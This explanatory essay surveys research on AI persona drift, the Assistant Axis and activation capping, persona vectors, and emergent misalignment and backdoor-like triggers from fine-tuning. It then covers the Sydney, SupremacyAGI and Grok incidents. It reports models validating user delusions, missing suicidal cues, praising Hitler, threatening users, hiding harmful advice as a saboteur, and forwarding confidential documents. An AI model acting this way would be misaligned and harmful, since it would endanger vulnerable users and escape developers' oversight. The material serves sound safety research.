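So far, the evidence about a model's character has come from what it writes. Researchers who can run a model on their own computers can also examine its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The activations might reveal a change of character before it leads to a harmful reply, and researchers can alter them to see whether the character changes too.

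A language model processes text in dozens of layers. After each layer, it has a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called an activation, which we can think of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, so an activation's position along a direction shows how strongly the concept is present. This position, called the projection, is the dot product ⟨h, v⟩ of the activation h and a direction v of length 1. In two dimensions, for example, the activation (5, 10) has a projection of 5 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 11 on the direction (0.6, 0.8).

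In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that shows how close a model is to its default assistant character. They used three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

### A map of 275 characters

The researchers listed 275 roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4, from ordinary people, such as a gamer, to an oracle and a hive. For each role, the model answered the same 240 questions under five different system prompts, giving 1,200 answers. The questions were meant to bring out differences in character, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. To record the default assistant, the researchers asked the same questions with no system prompt or with a neutral one, such as "Respond as yourself."

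A model judge then sorted the answers. In some, the model fully played the role and never mentioned being an AI. In others, it identified as an AI but showed some of the role's traits. The researchers discarded answers in which it did not play the role at all.

They averaged the activations over all the tokens in a role's remaining answers to get a single point, called a role vector. Every role answered the same questions, so differences between the vectors should mostly reflect character rather than subject matter. Fully and partly played versions of a role got separate vectors, so each model had between 377 and 463.

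Lu and colleagues then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the points differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The characters therefore differ in far fewer ways than their number suggests. But the same directions accounted for only 19–34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies. The rest probably reflects what a reply is about and how its sentences are built.

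The first component was remarkably similar in all three models. At one end were roles like evaluator, reviewer and consultant, and at the other were bards, ghosts and sea monsters. The default assistant was almost at the professional end. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, it was 0.03 from the edge, while on the next nine components it was always at least 0.27 from either edge. (The second component in Qwen and Llama runs from swarms and hives to teenagers and procrastinators.)

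Since the largest difference between characters seemed to be how much they resemble the assistant, the researchers measured this difference directly:

Assistant Axis = average activation of the default assistant − average of the fully played role vectors

The subtraction gives roughly the same direction as the first component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer, where 1 would mean identical directions. Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction because the first component might represent something else in another model. In the older Llama 3.1 70B, for example, it did not clearly separate the assistant from other characters.

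In Qwen, the traits closest to the assistant end of the axis include transparent, grounded and flexible, and those at the other end include enigmatic, subversive and dramatic. The far end is an average over many roles, from pirates to wraiths, rather than any one character. A different list of roles would produce a slightly different axis.

### Pushing a model away from the assistant

A direction can accompany a change of character without influencing it. To test whether the axis influences character, Lu and colleagues steered the models, which means adding a multiple of the axis to the activations as the model writes. They gave each model one of 50 roles close to the assistant, then asked it questions about itself.

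When researchers gave Qwen the role of a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen, a language model. When they steered it away from the assistant persona, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. When they steered it further, it said its name was C-17 and that it prayed to the god of the code. Qwen mostly invented human lives, Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Llama did both about equally. With enough steering, all three could start writing mystical, theatrical prose.

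This style resembles the bliss state, but the connection is uncertain. Ko and Geiping suggest that persona drift and attractor states are related, and that without a human partner a model's character converges to whatever its training reinforced most. We might expect that to be the assistant end of the axis. GPT-5.2's endless procedures would fit this prediction, but Claude's talk of cosmic unity would not. Lu and colleagues did not measure self-conversations, but researchers could test this fairly easily by having two copies of an open model talk to each other, projecting their activations onto the axis, and seeing which way they move.

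The researchers also steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, using the axis from each model's post-trained version. They gave the base models unfinished sentences such as "My job is to" and collected 400 continuations at each steering strength. When steered towards the assistant, the models described supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, more often and a religious purpose less often. After "I would describe myself as", they used more words like "friendly", "kind" and "helpful".

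The axis therefore seems to draw on helpful human characters that the model learned from its original training text, and the idea of being an AI was added later, as persona selection predicts. The paper also reports that role vectors from the base and post-trained versions of Gemma are nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the base model only processed answers the post-trained model had written. The similarity shows that both versions represent the same text in much the same way, but not that the base model would have written it.

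### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues tested whether models move along the axis in ordinary use by having simulated users talk to them about coding, writing, the user's emotional problems, and the nature of AI. They created five users for each subject and gave each user 20 topics, for a total of 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. One user was a physics and computer science student with a confusing bug, and another was a graduate student whose perfectionism made minor criticism feel like a threat. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 took turns playing the users. The tested model had no system prompt, so its drift can't be due to fading attention to an assigned role.

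The researchers averaged the activations in each reply and projected them onto the axis. In coding and writing conversations, the models mostly stayed near the assistant end. In therapy-like conversations and discussions about AI, all three models moved well away from it with each of the three simulators. Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because users asked for a particular creative voice. Llama drifted most when the subject was AI.

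Lu and colleagues then grouped the user messages by meaning and compared the replies that followed. Replies stayed close to the assistant persona after technical questions, how-to questions, editing requests and small, well-defined tasks. They were furthest from it when users shared something painful, asked for writing in a specific voice, or pushed the model to reflect on itself. One user complained that the model was "still hedging", and another demanded to know "what the air tastes like when the tokens run out".

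Few real users talk like that. Lu and colleagues also told the simulators that the role-play was meant to evoke "interesting persona behavior" from the other model, and that they should not be polite or say goodbye. The simulators may therefore have pushed harder than people normally would, especially in the discussions about AI. A researcher read the transcripts to check that they seemed natural, but Lu and colleagues accept that a study with human users would be better evidence.

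### Where a reply lands and how far it moved

The latest user message predicted the position of the next reply quite well. For each model, the researchers turned 15,000 user messages into embeddings, then used regression to predict each reply's position. R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, was between 0.53 and 0.77. When they tried to predict how far the reply had moved from the previous one, R² was only 0.10.

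These results are compatible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a request for a checklist always produces a reply at 8 on the axis. If the previous reply was at 8, the change is 0, and if it was at 3, the change is 5. The request alone determines the new position, but the change also depends on the previous reply, which the regression did not include. Neighbouring messages also tend to be about similar things, so most changes are small and partly random.

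Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. That is plausible, but the two R² values don't prove it. By the tenth turn of a discussion about consciousness, the user's message reflects the conversation so far, so earlier turns can still affect the reply through that message. Some of the predictive accuracy may also come from distinguishing messages about consciousness from messages about code. A cleaner test would give the model the same message after several different conversations.

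If Lu and colleagues are right, "drift" is a slightly misleading word, because the model's character shifts in response to each message and has little tendency to keep moving on its own. A change of subject should therefore bring it back, as happened in one of their case studies. Qwen began far from the assistant character because the first message had assigned it a different one, and it consistently gave unethical advice. After several requests for practical explanations, it was back in the assistant's usual range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the reruns.

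### Distance and danger

A model can leave the assistant character without becoming dangerous, so Lu and colleagues tested how often it gives harmful answers at different positions. They paired each of the 275 roles with ten unrelated questions to produce 2,750 opening exchanges. After each opening, they asked 440 harmful questions, one at a time, and had a model judge whether the answers were harmful.

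The further the model's first reply was from the assistant, the more often its second reply was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model, so this distance accounts for roughly 15–27% (the correlation squared) of the differences in harmfulness between openings. Much of the rest depends on which character the model is playing. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

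Harmful answers were very rare at the assistant end of the axis, so the axis is better at showing that a model is probably safe than that it is dangerous. A model that has left the assistant character can take on a harmful one, but it could just as easily take on a harmless one, such as a bard.

This test used assigned roles, so it doesn't directly measure the harm caused by gradual drift. The paper relies instead on a few case studies in which a person or another model played a vulnerable user. In one, the user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen, by then far from its assistant persona, told the user, "You're touching the edges of something real." In another, Qwen promised to be the user's companion forever as the user withdrew from everyone else. In a similar conversation, Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind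 and failed to recognise it as a sign of suicidal thoughts.

Emotional conversations move a model away from the assistant, even though therapists are among the characters at the assistant end. But these replies don't sound like a therapist's. Qwen didn't ask about the worried relatives, as a therapist would, and behaved more like a devoted, melodramatic friend.

### How activation capping works

If distance from the assistant makes harm more likely, limiting that distance might help. Lu and colleagues propose activation capping, which changes an activation only when it is too far from the assistant end:

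h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis with length 1, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. (Despite the name, the method sets a floor.)

Suppose the projection is 2 and the floor is 5. The difference is 2 − 5 = −3, so the minimum of the difference and 0 is −3. Subtracting −3 times v is the same as adding 3v, which raises the projection by 3, from 2 to 5, because v has length 1. If the projection were 7, the difference would be 2, the minimum would be 0, and the activation would not change.

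The length of v matters because adding 3v raises an activation's dot product with v by 3 if v has length 1, but by 12 if v has length 2. The formula changes activations only along v, so information about the topic, the language or the user's name should mostly survive. Ordinary steering adds the same amount to every activation, including those that were already fine.

Capping a single layer had too little effect, so the researchers capped several neighbouring ones. Capping worked best at layers 46–53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56–71 of Llama's 80. They set the floor at the 25th percentile of 912,000 recorded projections, which they say is about where the average default answer lies.

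That is puzzling, because the default assistant should be near the top of the range, not a quarter of the way up. The percentiles may start from the other end. *Social Priors* (2026), which used the released axis and settings, describes a vector that points away from the assistant. If the percentiles were computed with the same vector, the floor is stricter than "25th percentile" suggests.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 adversarial persona prompts, which are meant to make a model give harmful answers. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. Without capping, the three models in the study gave harmful answers to 65–89% of these prompts. A 60% reduction would leave harmful answers to 26–35% of them.

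The reduction had almost no cost on four tests of ability:

| Test | What it measures | Problems used |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 |
| MMLU Pro | General knowledge | 1,400 |
| GSM8k | School mathematics | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

Some settings raised the scores slightly. But the researchers tried many combinations of layers and floors and reported the one that did best on these same measures, so its scores are probably a little higher than they would be on new questions. None of the tests covers fiction or role-play, where we would most expect a method that holds a model near its assistant character to do damage.

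The evidence on gradual drift again comes from the case studies. When the researchers replayed the users' messages with capping switched on, the models gave more sensible replies. Qwen stopped encouraging one user's delusions, and Llama recognised the other user's distress and suggested contact with other people. These results are encouraging, but they come from only a few cases, which the researchers had also used to check the chosen settings. The users' messages were also recorded beforehand, and a user talking to a capped model might never have reached the same point.

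### Directions for single traits

The Assistant Axis builds on persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector represents one trait, such as evil or flattery, instead of overall closeness to the assistant. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to extract one. A model answers 20 questions under five versions of an instruction to show the trait, and also answers under instructions to show the opposite. A judge scores the answers, and the researchers keep only those that are coherent and clearly show what they should. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations:

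v = average with the trait − average with its opposite

Researchers can then monitor the trait by projecting a reply's activations onto v. A developer might do this after fine-tuning a model to check whether it flatters more than before, or use v to find training examples that would increase flattery.

To strengthen the trait, Moskvoretskii and colleagues add the vector to the activations:

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

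Dividing v by its length, ‖v‖, gives it length 1. Multiplying by μ, the typical length of the model's activations, then scales it to match them, and c sets the strength. If μ is 50 and c is 0.2, this adds 10 units in the direction of the trait. A negative c suppresses the trait.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) describes another use of trait vectors, called preventative steering, in which developers add the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training should change the model's weights less to produce it. Once the developers remove the vector, the model should show less of the trait than it would have without the steering.

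The Assistant Axis can detect that a model has left its usual character without anyone guessing what it will turn into, but it doesn't separate the angel from the demon. A persona vector for evil should separate them, though it can't detect departures from the usual character in general. A developer who wants to watch for harmful drift would probably need both.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also traced when these directions form. They extracted vectors for evil, flattery, rudeness and humour from 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B's original training. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of that training, although the one for humour was still weak at the end. The early vectors differed a lot from the final ones (their cosine similarity was about 0.3), but they could still steer the finished chat model.

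Post-training therefore did not have to create these traits, but it changed how readily the model expressed them. Training on example answers weakened rudeness, while evil and flattery decreased only at the preference-training stage. The results were similar in another model, Apertus 8B. This supports the view that post-training selects a character from what the base model has already learned, but both models are small and the four traits cover only part of a character.

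### When a direction is not a control

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) argues that traits differ in how they respond to steering, so persona vectors don't work like sliders, with one for each trait. Some traits come naturally to a model, some respond to steering, and others resist it. Steerable traits can also interfere with each other when researchers combine them. The standard method for extracting a vector needs examples of the model showing the trait, so it sometimes finds no usable vector. A vector from a related fine-tuned model can still work in such cases, so a failed extraction doesn't show that the model lacks the trait.

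A direction that detects a personality trait well may work less well for steering the model. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a study by Frising and Balcells that found this for the Big Five traits. Bhandari and colleagues found that these directions are not independent, so making a model more agreeable could also change how outgoing it is.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for a direction behind a model's tendency to give in when a user disputes a correct answer. It found no usable direction in models with fewer than 7 billion parameters. In larger models, removing the direction eliminated only about a quarter of the behaviour, whereas earlier research had found that a single direction is responsible for most refusals. The paper also reports a direction that passed a careful statistical test but had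 no detectable effect on what the model did.

The Assistant Axis can have the same problem. *Social Priors* fine-tuned models on different descriptions of AI users to see how this affects trust and cooperation. All four fine-tuned versions moved away from the assistant end of the axis, and the antisocial version moved furthest. But when the researchers capped the activations to hold the models closer to the assistant end, the models still endorsed the claims from their training. The average sum transferred in a test of cooperation hardly changed for the prosocial version ($5.78 to $5.55) and fell for the antisocial one ($4.01 to $3.29).

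In this experiment, movement along the axis was apparently a by-product of the training, not the cause of the new behaviour. Capping may work better when a prompt or conversation has changed the character than when training has changed it by altering the weights. Research on the internal features behind emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task makes a model broadly harmful, deals with changes caused by training.

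### The assistant underneath a role

A single axis also can't show whether a model playing a role has replaced the assistant or added something to it. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied this with sparse autoencoders, programs that break activations down into many features that often correspond to recognisable ideas. They compared Gemma 3 4B answering as the assistant, playing one of four personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy), and writing a story about other characters.

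The personas kept a core of the assistant's features. In the middle layer examined, role-play shared 44 features with the assistant, while story-writing shared seven. Later layers added more of what made each persona distinct, first its style and then concepts such as "dog" or "teacher". When the model was writing a story, none of the features that bring out the assistant's own traits remained in the later layers.

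When the researchers strengthened some early features in the middle of a role, the model went back to being the assistant and explained how it would play the part instead of speaking as the persona.

Other features marked what Danilov and colleagues call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model is absorbed in a role or story. Even without a role, the model sometimes entered this mode when a user expressed strong emotions, and it then became bizarre and theatrical. Gemma entered it immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns. Danilov and colleagues think the mode corresponds to drift along the Assistant Axis, which would fit the results for therapy-like conversations.

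These findings suggest that a role does not simply replace the assistant. If the assistant's features remain active under a persona, that might help explain why models often still refuse harmful requests in character. However, both models are very small by current standards, and the main dataset consists of 50-token replies to emotional messages. A model that has played a persona for hours might retain less of the assistant.

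### Other languages, longer sessions and closed models

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) tested the published capping settings for Qwen 3 32B and found that floors calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages. The researchers measured where the default assistant sits in each language relative to the English floor. If it sits below the floor, capping alters ordinary replies, and if it sits far above, the model can drift a long way before capping does anything. Developers would therefore have to calibrate the method for each language, and possibly for other large changes in style.

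Another limitation is that Lu and colleagues stopped after 15 turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) compared 23 models from ten organisations in much longer sessions, where they worked as coding agents. Many of them drifted, although coding was one of the most stable subjects in the Assistant Axis study. Some drifted almost at once and others after tens of steps, while one hardly changed. The drift mainly affected the models' tone and how they described themselves. Reasoning models were not reliably steadier than others.

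Summarising the context to shorten it, as coding agents often do when they run out of space, did not reliably restore the original character. Adding a prompt that reminded the models of their role made all of them sound more like the usual assistant. But *ContextEcho* measures only what models write, so it doesn't show whether they also moved along the Assistant Axis, or whether a model that sounds restored has returned to its original position.

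Measuring what changes inside a model requires access to its activations, which outside researchers don't have for closed models such as GPT or Claude. All three models in the Assistant Axis study are open, and none was among the most capable even when the paper came out. None of them reasoned before answering, and the researchers switched off Qwen's thinking mode. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which could run the same measurements on Claude, but the paper reports none for Claude. A reasoning model might move away from the assistant character in its hidden reasoning and return to it in the reply, or do the opposite, so researchers would need to measure the reasoning and the reply separately.

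## Harmful characters from training and in released chatbots

When a user persuades a chatbot to play a tyrant, the character normally disappears at the end of the conversation, because the model's weights haven't changed. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the weights. A harmful character that comes from fine-tuning can therefore appear in every new conversation, even if nobody asks for it.

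The two kinds of character can sound identical, so Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for a difference in the activations. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, such as Darwin, and collected false claims that each would have believed, for instance that an invisible aether carries light. They then used a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, to score how true each claim appeared from the model's activations, with 0 as the average for false statements and 1 as the average for true ones. They also wrote a false claim into the model's side of the conversation, told it that many experts disagree, and counted how often it maintained the claim.

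| Source of the character | Shift towards "true" | Claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

With only a system prompt, the model always gave the character's identity when asked, but its internal scores hardly changed. Fine-tuning on answers in character didn't change them much either, so altering the weights is not enough to make a model adopt the character internally. The bottom row is only roughly comparable with the others because it comes from a different set of claims, including denials of historical atrocities. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that the probe might measure how likely a statement is to appear in text rather than whether the model treats it as true.

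### Insecure code and hostile answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and didn't mention it. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this result emergent misalignment.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two controls in that study. One used the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the user explicitly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misalignment on ordinary questions. The second control is more informative because the model learned to write the same insecure code but had no reason to infer malice from it.

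*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* repeats the experiment on four models. Each answered eight open-ended questions 30 times, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
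| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the Qwen scores, so for those models some of the decline comes from fine-tuning in general. The averages don't show how the bad answers are distributed. If harmful answers scored 10 and all others 95 (invented numbers), GPT-4o's average of 67.7 would mean that about a third of its answers were harmful. None of the four models lost a detectable amount of accuracy on the MMLU exam, so the lower scores don't simply reflect a general loss of ability.

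Training on data other than code can also make a model misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of bad advice in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Fine-tuning on correct advice in the same fields did not cause misalignment. Bad advice also misaligned a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the fine-tuning wasn't just undoing the model's refusals.

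They got the same effect from reinforcement learning on the reasoning model o3-mini. The model received only a score that rewarded wrong answers, with no examples of a malicious assistant to copy. This suggests that the malicious character was already easy for the model to adopt.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also cause misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This caused some broad misalignment, while training on popular tastes caused none. Perhaps the unpopular answers sound like a contrarian's, and contrarians in the pretraining text are often unpleasant in other ways.

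### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues tried to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on some of the text from GPT-4o's original training, which gave them 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's activity before and after the harmful fine-tuning and kept 1,000 whose activity had risen. Then they steered the model with each of these and chose the ten that controlled misalignment best.

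The strongest was the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it activates on prompts that try to get around a model's rules by giving the model a persona. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed their bad behaviour. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison.

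Their explanation is close to persona selection. A nasty character from the original training text is more likely to write insecure code, so strengthening it helps the model predict the fine-tuning examples, but also strengthens the character's other habits. The reasoning models provide some support for this, because after training on wrong answers their hidden reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or AntiGPT.

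Several of the other features represent sarcasm, including satirical bad advice, so the misalignment involves more than a single villainous character. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did produce factual errors. The ten features were selected in a search for features that cause misalignment, so what they represent is more interesting than the fact that they cause it.

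Later work strengthens the causal claim. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models, and steering with a single one produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They traced the features to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning also suppressed features connected with being an assistant. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a set of persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning and compares their effect with that of random directions. Because of this order, the directions can't be merely a description of changes caused by that fine-tuning.

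*Persona-Model Collapse* gives a partly different account, in which harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to play other people. When GPT-4o answered a moral questionnaire as 100 assorted personas, 19% of its ratings were the lowest or highest possible. After training on insecure code, that share rose to 73%, and the personas' answers varied more between attempts. But training on secure code also raised the share, to 48%, so ordinary fine-tuning produces much of this increase too. The two accounts are compatible, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the reason for such broad effects is still contested.

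### Learning to be Hitler from harmless facts

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues showed in *Weird Generalization* that a model can adopt a notorious identity from individually harmless facts. Their data, which Dubiński and colleagues later reused, contains 90 questions and answers that match Hitler's biography (for example, the favourite composer is Wagner) and 3,000 ordinary examples. The biographical questions all ask for the answer in an unusual format.

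None of the 90 answers in this training data had to express a hateful opinion. After training on it, GPT-4.1 normally behaved well and identified itself as ChatGPT. But when a question used the unusual format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

Checking each example separately might not help, because answers that each fit many people can together fit very few. If every answer fits one person in ten and the answers are independent, three answers narrow a million people down to a thousand, and six narrow them down to one. The real facts aren't independent and a model doesn't calculate like this, but 90 facts together leave very few candidates.

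The character can be a type of person rather than a particular one. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, and it began to answer unrelated questions like someone from the nineteenth century. The effect was much weaker in open models. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding modern bird names to the training data could make the old-fashioned character much stronger in those models. The contrast apparently helps the model learn which cue goes with which character, and the old-fashioned character then appears only when its cue does. Diluting harmful data with clean data may therefore fail to weaken a harmful character, and could strengthen it.

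### Good data and its limits

Emergent misalignment looks easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code. Only 0.1% of its answers were then misaligned, and these came down to a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned.

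Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such repairs hold when a question resembles the harmful training data. They trained a model on insecure code mixed with good chat examples, then asked it the usual open-ended questions, with and without a system prompt telling it to write its answer inside Python code.

| Share of insecure code | Model | Misaligned, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | 22.3% |
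| 20% | GPT-4.1 | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | 43.3% |

Without the Python format, misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and below 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in all these mixtures. A developer who asked only ordinary questions would have thought the models were almost free of misalignment.

The cue that triggers misaligned answers can be a subject as well as a format. After training on recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip.

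Good data seems to work better after the harmful training than alongside it. When 10,000 good examples were added afterwards, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time in the Python format, still several times its rate without the format but far below 25%.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Tan and colleagues used an alternative called inoculation prompting. They kept the harmful examples unchanged but put a system prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each one during training, then removed it for testing. In a toy example, every training answer is in Spanish and in capitals, and the system prompt says that the model always speaks Spanish. When tested without the prompt, the model writes in capitals but still answers in English. Because the prompt already leads the model to answer in Spanish, training puts less pressure on it to change its default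 language.

The evil prompt greatly reduced misalignment from training on insecure code, examples of gaming a test, and unpopular tastes, while the models still learned the narrow task. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in code worked, but a similar one that mentioned only code did not. Betley's control about teaching a security class probably worked for the same reason.

Inoculation can also leave a trigger behind. Dubiński and colleagues found that models inoculated with the evil-assistant prompt could still be misaligned when told to be a "maximally truth-seeking AI", a prompt that did not misalign GPT-4.1 without the fine-tuning. They then tried to inoculate against the Hitler character by training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. This suppressed the character in nine of ten training runs. But when they put the instruction back, those nine models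 almost always gave their name as Hitler, compared with 31% of the time without inoculation. Some did so even when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character. A different inoculation prompt left a much narrower trigger, so the method may depend a lot on the prompt's wording.

The teaching control also looks less reassuring now. GPT-4.1, trained on insecure code that users had openly requested, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a similar note about preparing a class. GPT-4o almost never did.

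Training on the model's own answers helped in some cases. For GPT-4.1, it cut misalignment under the exact inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6% and eliminated it under the two other prompts tested. Companies' reinforcement learning also uses the model's own answers, so such prompts may trigger misalignment less often in their models than the experiments suggest.

### Training a better character

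Both of those remedies try to stop a bad character from forming. Character training instead gives the assistant a fuller character from the start, which should leave less for other text to fill in. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this but have not published the details. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built a public version and tried it with 11 characters on three small open models.

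They began with a "constitution" of about ten statements in the first person, such as a promise to bring humour to serious subjects. A larger model read the constitution and answered questions in character. The small model answered the same questions without it, and preference training then taught the small model to favour the in-character answers. Next, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on itself and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, and the researchers trained it on the results. (Self-conversation can therefore build up a character on purpose, as well as exaggerate one by accident.)

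To test the characters, the researchers told the models to stop role-playing and answer as their real selves. Models with only a system prompt often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant, while the trained models mostly kept their character. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply and the trained model had to continue. A classifier trying to recognise the intended character scored 0.95 out of 1 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. For models trained without the stage of reflections and self-conversations, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84.

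Character training can also make harmful characters stable. One of the 11 characters was a saboteur that hides harmful advice in helpful-looking answers, and the method worked on it too. The models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Maiya and colleagues didn't test whether a good character protects a model from later training on insecure code.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports mixed results on the safety of such models. After character training, its models showed no blatant emergent misalignment and refused a harmful request that the ordinary model gpt-oss-20b answered. But a judge flagged subtle misalignment in 15.0% to 40.5% of their answers, compared with 1.0% for gpt-oss-20b. Some of those answers were only politically sensitive, so the figures may overstate the harm. A test with tools gave stronger evidence, as two of the character-trained models forwarded confidential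 documents to an outside address, while gpt-oss-20b declined to do so with the same prompt.

Persona vectors may also give developers some warning of a bad character. According to Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, the vector for a trait such as evil becomes active before the model starts its reply.

### Sydney, SupremacyAGI and Grok

Outsiders can't repeat most public failures under controlled conditions, so the causes below rest largely on what the companies said at the time.

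| Chatbot | What set it off | What it did | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing ("Sydney"), February 2023 | Long conversations | Declared love and spoke of hacking | Limited the length of conversations |
| Copilot ("SupremacyAGI"), February 2024 | One message from the user | Demanded worship and threatened torture | Patched the prompt |
| Grok, July 2025 | Instructions from the company, plus hostile threads | Posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler | Removed the instructions |

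Sydney was Microsoft's code name for its Bing chatbot. According to Understanding AI, the chatbot became increasingly bizarre during a two-hour conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, said it wanted to hack other computers and encouraged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said in a blog post the same month that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or prompt it to respond in a tone the company hadn't intended, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's questions. Microsoft soon limited sessions to five turns. The limit fits Microsoft's explanation but doesn't prove it, because a short session also gives a user less time to provoke the chatbot on purpose.

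A single message could make Copilot, Microsoft's later chatbot, adopt a harmful persona. A Reddit user told it that they didn't like its new name, SupremacyAGI, or the legal duty to worship it, and asked if they could still call it Copilot. Both the name and the duty were fictitious. In a typical reply, the chatbot insisted on the name, called itself the user's master and threatened pain and death for people who objected. Microsoft called the prompt an "exploit" and patched it within days. The message is worded as a complaint, but it works as a persona prompt because it gives the model a name, a status and a history to continue.

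On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on X, made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised four days later and blamed a software change that had added old instructions to Grok's prompt for 16 hours. It said the underlying model was not at fault. One of the instructions described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so in a hateful thread Grok would tend to reply hatefully. xAI said it had found in tests that these instructions were the main causes.

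Dubiński and colleagues tested the same two instructions on GPT-4.1. The instructions didn't make the ordinary model misaligned, but they brought out a lot of misalignment in a model that had been trained on insecure code with the evil-assistant prompt. This is only indirect evidence about Grok, which is a different model and was answering real threads, but it suggests that an instruction that is fairly safe with one model can make another behave very badly. xAI's explanation may therefore be accurate but incomplete.

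### Spiral personas and delusions

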